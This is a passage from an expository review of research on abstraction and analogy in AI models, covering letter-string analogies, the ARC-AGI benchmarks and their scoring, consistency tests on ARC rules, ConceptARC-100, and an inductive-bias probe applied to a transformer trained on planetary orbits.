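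A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code received the puzzles without being told to use code and without any mention of positions. For a puzzle in which "qahv" becomes "qahm", it wrote a few lines of code to look up each letter's position, found that the last letter had moved from 15 to 17, and applied the same two-step shift to the other string.

In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right, far below people, while GPT-4 with the ability to run code did about as well as people. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

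GPT-4 with code probably did not succeed by memorizing answers. Hodel and West had put their puzzles online before the training cutoff for this version of GPT-4, but it did equally well on puzzles using a second alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up.

Although GPT-4 with code did about as well as people overall, its accuracy varied widely between types of puzzle. The preprint's error counts imply that it solved 70 of 120 puzzles, including 19 of the 20 in which the last letter changes to a later one, but none of the 20 that require repairing a sequence. Repairs are awkward because more than one rule can fit the example. In the ordinary alphabet, for instance, the solver might see "bfghi" become "efghi" and have to change "hirkl" in the same way. The intended answer is "hijkl", which replaces the letter that breaks the sequence, but the rule "replace the first letter with e" also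 fits and gives "eirkl". Of GPT-4's 20 wrong answers on repairs, 16 followed some other valid rule of this sort.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that these puzzles require counting. A person can see that v comes after h in an altered alphabet without knowing that h is the 15th letter. In their view, the altered alphabets were meant to test the ability to recognize succession in a new order, which is itself an abstraction, and a model that first turns letters into numbers avoids that test. They take the failures as evidence that the models often lack general reasoning and depend on similarity to their training data. Webb and colleagues think the failures instead show weakness in a supporting skill, counting, and point out that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms.

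The two measurements of GPT-4 are compatible. GPT-4 could name the letter after h, but when it saw h and v together, it could not reliably tell that they were one step apart. Solving the puzzle takes both abilities. Test scores cannot settle the disagreement, which is largely over whether noticing the step is part of the analogy or only preparation for it.

Other results do bear on how general the weakness was. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave short letter strings to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to several models. They then repeated the same kinds of puzzle with Greek letters and with a made-up list of keyboard symbols. The table gives accuracy in percent:

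| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did better than the children with the Latin alphabet but worse with symbols. But when Stevenson and colleagues tested one rule at a time, all the models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet. They had trouble with rules that depend on order, such as moving back one step or forward two. Together with the results on symbol matrices, which left out rules that need an order, this suggests that the models could handle unfamiliar symbols but had trouble with unfamiliar sequences, which favours Webb and colleagues' narrower diagnosis.

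Difficulty with counting doesn't explain all of the models' errors. Moving the empty cell in a matrix requires no extra counting, but it sharply lowered GPT-4's scores. Claude 3.5 could find neighbouring symbols about as well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy scores fell. The models also had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

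Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have that room. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 of Webb and colleagues' puzzles each. These are the percentages that matched the intended answer exactly:

| Model | Letters one step apart | Letters two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
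| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on the two-step puzzles. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4, which is no longer new, made hardly any mistakes. The old failure on shuffled alphabets has therefore disappeared in the strongest of these models but remains in weaker ones, especially GLM-5.3.

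Repairing a sequence remained the hardest type of puzzle for most of the models. On the two-step puzzles, Kimi-K3 got 48% of the repairs right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct and did not classify the errors, so some of the errors may be valid answers under another rule, as most of GPT-4's were.

Memory may have contributed to GPT-5.4's near-perfect score, because all the puzzles used a single shuffled alphabet and, like SCAN and COGS, have been public for years. The paper also does not report whether the models could run code. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the one-step puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, so the amount of reasoning mattered somewhat. That score is still far above the 21.7% that GPT-4 managed without code, but the comparison does not show which side was right about GPT-4, since more reasoning could help a model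 both count and find the relation.

### Analogies between distant subjects

Letter-string analogies stay within one subject, even when the alphabet changes. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead tests analogies between real-world subjects and patterns of coloured squares. Its 200 tasks use the format of the ARC grid puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to draw the result for a new grid.

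In one task, teal squares stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water, but nobody tells the solver this. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the number of blue squares produced equals the number of teal and red squares used up. A person who thinks of melting will grasp most of the rule immediately. Other tasks draw on pulleys, candles on a cake, cats and the orbits of planets.

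Eighty students tried the tasks, with at least six assigned to each one. Chen and colleagues marked all answers by hand, once strictly and once allowing for small slips in the drawing. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Solver | Exact answers only | Small slips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2 | 43.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7 | 24.9 |
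| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

The gap between students and models is wider than it looks, because each student had one attempt at a task, while each model had twelve and needed only one success. At least two students solved 93.5% of the tasks exactly, so few of the tasks are unreasonable. However, the models ran at their default reasoning settings and had to write out the finished grid without using code, which can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5's very low score in particular may not reflect the best it could do.

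A right answer is also imperfect evidence that the solver used an analogy. One task is based on Kepler's second law, under which a line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver could notice that the number of purple squares stays the same without thinking of planets. The researchers therefore asked the students what each task reminded them of. Students who named a fitting analogy were more often right, but the correlation was moderate (0.39). Among the models, the connection was clear in the pulley tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro always named a suitable analogy and got 67% right, while GPT 5.2 never named one and got none right.

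This suggests that some failures came from starting with the wrong idea. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a system in which Gemini 3 Pro proposes several real-world subjects for a task and GPT 5.2 writes a program for each. The system then checks the programs against the examples and revises them. It solved 9 of 17 tasks, chosen mostly because the models had rarely solved them directly. The system changes several things at once, so we can't attribute its success to the analogies alone.

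One task shows beads falling into a container and piling up. In an early trial with GPT-5, the system spent 15 rounds changing the same parts of its program without introducing the concept of a pile. When GPT 5.2 wrote the programs, the system needed at most three rounds. Newer models have since replaced all four models in the comparison, so the gap with the students may already be smaller.

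## Inferring a rule from a few examples

The puzzle format that *ARCANA* borrowed comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that a high score on one task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can obtain it with enough training data or by building in the solution. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent.

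A learner that can reuse structure from earlier cases needs fewer examples of a new one, so this efficiency is a sign of abstraction. The definition of efficiency also counts pretraining data. A model that solves a new puzzle from three examples looks very efficient if only those three count, but much less so if its training text counts too.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test whether a solver can infer a rule from a few examples. Each example is a before-and-after pair of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every task has its own rule, and official scores come from tasks that the organizers keep private, so a solver can't succeed by memorizing answers.

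One of the original tasks uses 3 by 3 grids with one grey cell in each row, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) describe in *PotARCin*. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Here are two made-up examples that follow such a rule, and a test:

| Row | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | grey on the right → green | grey on the right → green | grey on the left → ? |
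| Middle | grey in the centre → yellow | grey on the left → red | grey on the left → ? |
| Bottom | grey on the left → red | grey in the centre → yellow | grey on the right → ? |

After the first example, a solver might think that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. The second example rules this out, because its middle row turns red. The top row could still always turn green, with the grey cell's position mattering only in the other two rows. The simpler rule is that in every row, a grey cell on the left means red, one in the centre means yellow and one on the right means green. This gives red, red and green for the test.

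The examples never fully determine the rule. One program that generates extra examples for this task also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. That rule fits the original examples, but nothing in them suggests it. When Beger and colleagues had language models write programs for ARC rules and ran those programs on the broader examples from this generator, accuracy fell to roughly 3%. The programs' rules covered the kinds of grid in the original examples, which is all a solver could reasonably infer.

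People find the original tasks easy. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Computer programs did poorly on them for years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the foundation, which runs the tests and competitions. In 2024 the top score reached 53.5% with the help of test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a test task's own examples before the system answers.

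The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the format but using rules with more steps. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original. At least two members of the public solved each task, but the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player has to discover the rules of small turn-based games by acting. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Ten people tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed without having seen them before.

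The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the Foundation takes roughly the median number of actions, *h*, among the people who completed it. An AI agent that needs *a* actions receives

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a limit on the credit for being faster than people. A level that the agent doesn't complete counts as zero. The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on.

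Suppose an agent completes the first four levels of a five-level game:

| Level (and weight) | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 |

The game score is (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.09) / 15 = 3.39 / 15, or 22.6%. If the agent had been as efficient as people on the four levels it completed, it would have scored 10 / 15, or 66.7%. Squaring penalizes trial and error heavily, since an agent that needs twice as many actions as people loses three quarters of the credit.

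This makes the score closer to Chollet's definition than a count of completed games would be, but the score measures efficiency only in actions. The time an agent spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score, and neither does the amount of data it was trained on.

### From under 1% to 100%

Frontier models started near zero in March 2026. By December, one of them had a perfect score under some conditions. The figures for March come from the Foundation's launch paper, and those for July from The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those that the Foundation released on 4 December. All are percentages:

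| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

An agent that matched people on the first level of every five-level game but completed no others would score 6.7%, so the March models were failing even on these tutorial levels.

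The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the other column, the company's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these features in July. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning preserved.

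ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair comparison between companies and holds that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The provider's harness seems better for measuring the narrower ability to infer a rule from limited experience. Evidence about a game's rules builds up over many moves, and the people who set the baseline could remember their moves, whereas a model may score low in the standard harness only because it took poor notes.

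The results at different effort settings support this reading. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider's harness, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off. So once the model could keep its history, more reasoning made little difference. However, turning reasoning off doesn't remove the effects of training on reasoning.

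A harness designed specifically for these games can contain part of the solution. The launch paper describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. The models worked out the rules, using the method the researchers gave them. They reached 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, without any change to their weights.

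GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort in the provider's harness, also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected models to remain less efficient than humans even after they could complete the games. Its staff also read Astra's notes from the standard harness, where the model had invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, it planned its moves as commands to extend, retract or shorten particular coloured parts. Such notes are good evidence that it had inferred the mechanics, because a list of moves that had happened to succeed would look quite different.

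Entries to the ARC Prize must run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen's entry, under the name Fields Model, won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on the private tasks, and three other teams passed the 85% target. On ARC-AGI-3, the best competition entry scored 72.56%. The Foundation is working on a fourth version, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### How much of the credit belongs to pretraining

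Pretraining alone did not produce these scores. From 2019 to 2024, language models improved greatly as companies increased training data and computing power, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. According to the launch paper, even the newest base models, which do not reason or adapt during the test, performed poorly on it in March 2026. Scores rose only when companies introduced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

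The leading models add at least two stages after pretraining. One is reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, and the other is reasoning during the test. Both build on a pretrained model, so pretraining may still be necessary. Reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that the model already sometimes produces, and a network with random weights would hardly ever produce any. To measure what each stage contributes, a company would have to test the same model with and without it on the same puzzles, but the published scores come only from finished models.

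The Foundation thinks reasoning models do well only in subjects that their pretraining has covered and where a computer can check the answers. When it published this view, the results fitted, as every model scored below 1% on its new games. Later results are harder to reconcile with the view, because the designers had made each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. The view could still be right if companies have since trained their models on large numbers of similar games, but the Foundation can't check this from outside.

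Language models have probably been trained on puzzles from the earlier versions of ARC, or on similar ones. ARC puzzles are given to a language model as grids of digits, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The ARC Prize Foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, so its training data must have included ARC data. A company can also have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of these puzzles in the training data, one may closely resemble a private test puzzle even if nobody has leaked the test. Correct answers would then depend less on inferring a rule from the examples in the puzzle.

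For comparison, some small networks solve ARC puzzles without any pretraining. Faisal reports that one such network, with 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion weights and scored 24% on the private leaderboard. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It was trained on examples from the public puzzles, including examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers, and solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2.

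Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that uses no neural network. The system searches for the short program that best accounts for the examples, and hand-written detectors for core knowledge guide the search. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

These results show that a system can solve a fair share of the puzzles without broad data, though such data may still help with the rest. A network that starts from scratch may still be trained on a great many artificial puzzles. These networks can also do only ARC puzzles, whereas the models in the games table have many other uses.

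The strongest competition entries combine several sources of ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a pretrained open model with 176 billion weights. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs, and another stage revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agent records confirmed and rejected rules in files that it rereads later, while its weights stay fixed apart from one swap for weights trained with reinforcement learning. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, not to pretraining or any other single component.

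Even a perfect score would cover only one kind of abstraction. ARC's designers deliberately leave out language, numerals and cultural symbols, so the rules concern shapes, positions, movement and simple physics. These rules seem to test visuospatial reasoning rather than abstraction in general, although models usually receive the grids as text, not images. ARC Prize concedes that its games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed mechanics and definite goals, and doesn't treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

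### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can produce the correct grid without having the correct rule. In the puzzle with the grey cells, a solver who thinks the top row is always green will still produce the correct grid whenever that row's grey cell is on the right. The matrix puzzles in RAVEN have the same problem, except that the shortcut there is in the answer choices rather than in the examples.

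In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger and others asked models to describe in words the rules behind their answers. Beger and colleagues report that accuracy can overstate abstract reasoning, because some models rely on unintended shortcuts, or understate it, because some identify a plausible rule but fail to carry it out.

*PotARCin* goes further and tests whether models can use a rule in several ways. Besides the ordinary puzzle, each model had to do five things with the same examples:

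- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- find an input that would lead to a given output

The researchers checked the answers with programs that implement the intended rules. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new ones of their own. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model passed:

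| Model | Public: ordinary test | Public: all five | Public: all five, if independent | New: ordinary test | New: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

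Some of the drop from the ordinary test to all five is expected, because a model that must pass five tests has more chances to fail. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests at rates between 73.6% and 85.1%. If its results on the five tests were independent, it would have passed all five on 34.0% of puzzles, which is the product of the five rates. It passed all five on 46.6%. GPT-5.4's successes on different tests therefore tended to fall on the same puzzles, as one would expect if it had understood some rules and not others.

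The five tests show differences that the ordinary score does not. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score on the public puzzles but passed all five tests about as often as Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 did better than Kimi on the ordinary test but much worse on the five tests.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer on another test, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often models with a correct program went wrong on the other tests. From the published counts for all five models, this happened in about 7% of judgements on new pairs, 16% of attempts to make up a pair and 10% of attempts to find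 an input. So models that could write the rule as a program could usually apply it in the other tests too.

Even these errors may not be contradictions in the ordinary sense. Each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again and was never shown its own program. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. The researchers then repeated the tests on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Most of these failures seem to come from inconsistency between attempts, and a smaller share from switching between tests.

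Scores on the new puzzles are much lower, but it isn't clear why. The models had probably seen the public puzzles in training, and Beger and colleagues also consider the new ones harder than ARC-AGI-1. Some of the judging scores on the new puzzles are close to what a model could get without understanding the puzzles at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all five pairs correctly for 19% of the new puzzles, and a program that always answered "invalid" would have scored 16%.

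The study has no human scores on the five tests, so it doesn't show that people who solve a puzzle would pass all five. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. Newer models may be more consistent, since beating people on nearly every level of an unfamiliar game requires applying what was inferred many times in a row.

### ConceptARC-100

Different rules can depend on the same concept. For example, recolouring the lines inside a box and deleting the dots between two lines both depend on the idea of being inside something. ConceptARC, a 2023 collection by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, groups puzzles by 16 such concepts. It gives limited evidence about recent models because it has only ten puzzles per concept, and all of them have been public for years.

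*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new puzzles for the same concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow rectangle with small markers around it. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the puzzle is about inside and outside. If the selector instead picks the objects above some reference object, the puzzle is about above and below.

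The researchers used the program to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each concept. They reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Someone who hadn't made the puzzles could name the intended concept 96.75% of the time. A solver sees three examples and must then produce the right grid for ten test inputs, up from three test inputs in ConceptARC. A wrong rule that happens to work on one input is much less likely to work on all ten.

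Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models and trained two small networks from scratch, VARC with 18 million weights and TRM with 7 million. This table shows the three best reasoning models and both small networks, with accuracy in percent for some of the concepts:

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
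| Above and below | 73.4 | 75.3 | 57.0 | 37.1 | 14.6 |
| Inside and outside | 58.0 | 61.3 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 13.6 |
| Order | 40.3 | 28.3 | 16.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Same and different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Count | 33.3 | 27.5 | 16.9 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| All 16 concepts | 63.48 | 58.00 | 45.41 | 17.59 | 7.43 |

The reasoning models did best on puzzles where the answer depends on a position in the grid, and worst where they had to compare or count objects. Judging sameness is again among the hard cases, although networks can learn to do it well when it is the whole task. In these puzzles, a solver has to work out that sameness matters, find what should be the same, and then use the result. The counting scores may be low simply because many of the counting puzzles show the count as stripes laid over the grid, an unusual way to write a number.

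Mondorf and colleagues chose eight reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download, so that others could repeat the experiment. The results therefore don't show how well the leading closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, would do.

Qwen3.5-27B got all ten test inputs right on only 23.17% of the puzzles, and no other model did better. Suppose that it had the same 63.48% chance of success on every input, whatever the puzzle. It would then get all ten right with probability

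0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 0.011,

or on about 1% of the puzzles. Now suppose instead that it always knew either the whole rule or nothing. It would get all ten right on 63% of the puzzles and none right on the other 37%. The real figures are 23% with all ten right and 7% with none.

The successes cluster in particular puzzles. Perfect results were more than 20 times as common as they would be if errors were independent, so for some puzzles the model had something that worked reliably. But on 70% of the puzzles, it got some inputs right and others wrong. It may have had a rule that covered only some cases, a shortcut, or the right rule with occasional slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Slips spread evenly over all the puzzles can't explain the clustering, because they would produce perfect results on only 1% of puzzles, but slips that are common in some puzzles and rare in others could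 explain part of it.

Flawed puzzles probably account for little of the difference. For 68.88% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten inputs, so most puzzles were solvable on every input.

VARC and TRM were trained only on the examples from ConceptARC-100, three for each puzzle. VARC still beat three of the eight pretrained models, including Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.50% and has more than a thousand times as many weights. But VARC got all ten inputs right on only 2% of the puzzles. The researchers then retrained it with 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three. Its accuracy rose to 77.4%, with all ten right on 58.3% of the puzzles, better than any of the reasoning models.

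That comparison isn't fair to the reasoning models, which saw only three examples and had no training on the puzzles. But it does show that the best pretrained models have the advantage of needing few examples. A small network can learn these rules quite well with enough examples, but Qwen3.5-27B could apply many of them after three. This is the kind of efficiency that Chollet wanted to measure, if one ignores the earlier training. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B was also trained to reason, and the older Qwen3-32B was pretrained too but wasn't as efficient.

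### How the models group the puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues also examined what happens inside the networks while they process the examples. They recorded the list of numbers in each layer of Qwen3.5-27B at the end of the third example, when the model has all the information it needs to infer the rule. For each puzzle, they averaged these lists over eight different sets of examples to reduce the influence of particular grids.

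They then measured whether puzzles with a common feature have similar lists. For example, if the network groups puzzles by action, the lists for two puzzles that recolour objects should be closer to each other than to the list for a puzzle that moves them. This would happen by chance in 50% of cases. The early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action was strongest in layer 39, where the figures were 73.4% for action, 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector.

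The model grouped the puzzles more by action (what happens to the objects) than by the concepts in ConceptARC. Visual similarity explains only part of this. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells, the figure for action fell from 73.4% to 71.6%. The same visual features without the model gave about 60%.

An operation such as recolouring is an abstraction because many puzzles with different shapes and layouts share it. Concepts such as "inside" and "above" mostly determine which objects change, and a model could represent that in a way that has little effect on the overall similarity of two lists. The weaker grouping by concept therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept of "inside".

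The same analysis gives little evidence that this structure comes from pretraining. VARC, which was trained only on these puzzles, grouped them by operation even more strongly, at 86.2%. It also solved far fewer of the test inputs than Qwen3.5-27B, so a network can group puzzles by operation without being able to carry out most of the operations correctly. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the models use this grouping to produce their answers. They propose testing this by changing a puzzle's internal list to resemble those of another group and checking whether the model then applies that group's operation.

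## What a pretrained model assumes when data are scarce

When a few examples fit several rules, as they do in ARC puzzles, a model's inductive bias determines which rule it adopts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this bias to test what a model learned in pretraining. If a model has learned the structure behind its training data, it should rely on that structure when it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task.

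Their main example follows the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions precisely. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that Newton's laws also cover the motion of moons, comets and objects on earth, so they compress far more observations. A network that predicts orbits accurately may have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's law, or neither, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

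### The inductive bias probe

The researcher first has to specify the structure to test for, which Vafa and colleagues call a world model. It consists of a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*. In their simplest example, an agent starts at position 1 on a line and moves right, moves left or stays put. The input is the list of moves, and the state is the agent's position after those moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" are different inputs with the same state, because both leave the agent at position 2.

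The probe has five steps:

1. Pretrain a network to predict the next item in a sequence, here the next move.
2. Create 100 small datasets. In each one, give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and list 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Have all the copies label the same new inputs.
5. Check how often pairs of inputs receive the same label.

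There may be no right answer for a new input, since its state may not appear in the small dataset. The probe therefore measures whether the copies group inputs by state. If *m_D*(*x*) is the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D* gives to *x*, the two measures are

R-IB = P(*m_D*(*x*) = *m_D*(*x′*) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*)),

D-IB = 1 − P(*m_D*(*x*) = *m_D*(*x′*) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*)).

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same label. D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different labels. A network that labels everything 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so the probe needs both.

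Take the inputs A ("right"), B ("right, right, left") and C ("right, right"). A and B end at position 2, and C ends at position 3. Suppose one learner keeps track of the position and another looks only at the last move, which is the same for A and C. After four small datasets, they might give these labels:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Position learner: A, B, C | Last-move learner: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
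| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The position learner always gives A and B the same label, so its R-IB is 1. It gives C the same label as A or B in four of eight comparisons, so its D-IB is 0.5. With random labels, that is the highest expected D-IB for any learner whose predictions follow the states. The last-move learner gives A and B the same label only half the time (R-IB 0.5) and gives C the same label as A or B in six of eight comparisons (D-IB 0.25). Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

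Planets have continuous states, so for orbits the probe measures how far apart the predictions for two inputs are:

*I*(*x*, *x′*) = −E[(*m_D*(*x*) − *m_D*(*x′*))²],

where E is the average over the small datasets. The researchers compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network groups inputs as the oracle does, the two values agree for every pair.

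### Training a network on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out the planets' pull on each other. Each training sequence contains 1,000 observations of the coordinates of the planets and the star, taken either a week or six months apart. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so that a transformer could learn from orbits as a language model learns from text. The transformer had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

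The transformer predicted planets' positions in new solar systems very well, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 0.00000002, compared with 0.0001 for a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move. Even 100 steps ahead, its error was about a thousandth of the baseline's.

The pretrained model did poorly on the probe. The outputs in the small datasets were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), but the fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

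The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ the star's mass, *r* the distance between them and *G* a constant. For the eight planets of our solar system, the transformer received the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment, it learned from about 9,000 simulated systems, and the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions with symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and found a different formula each time:

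| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
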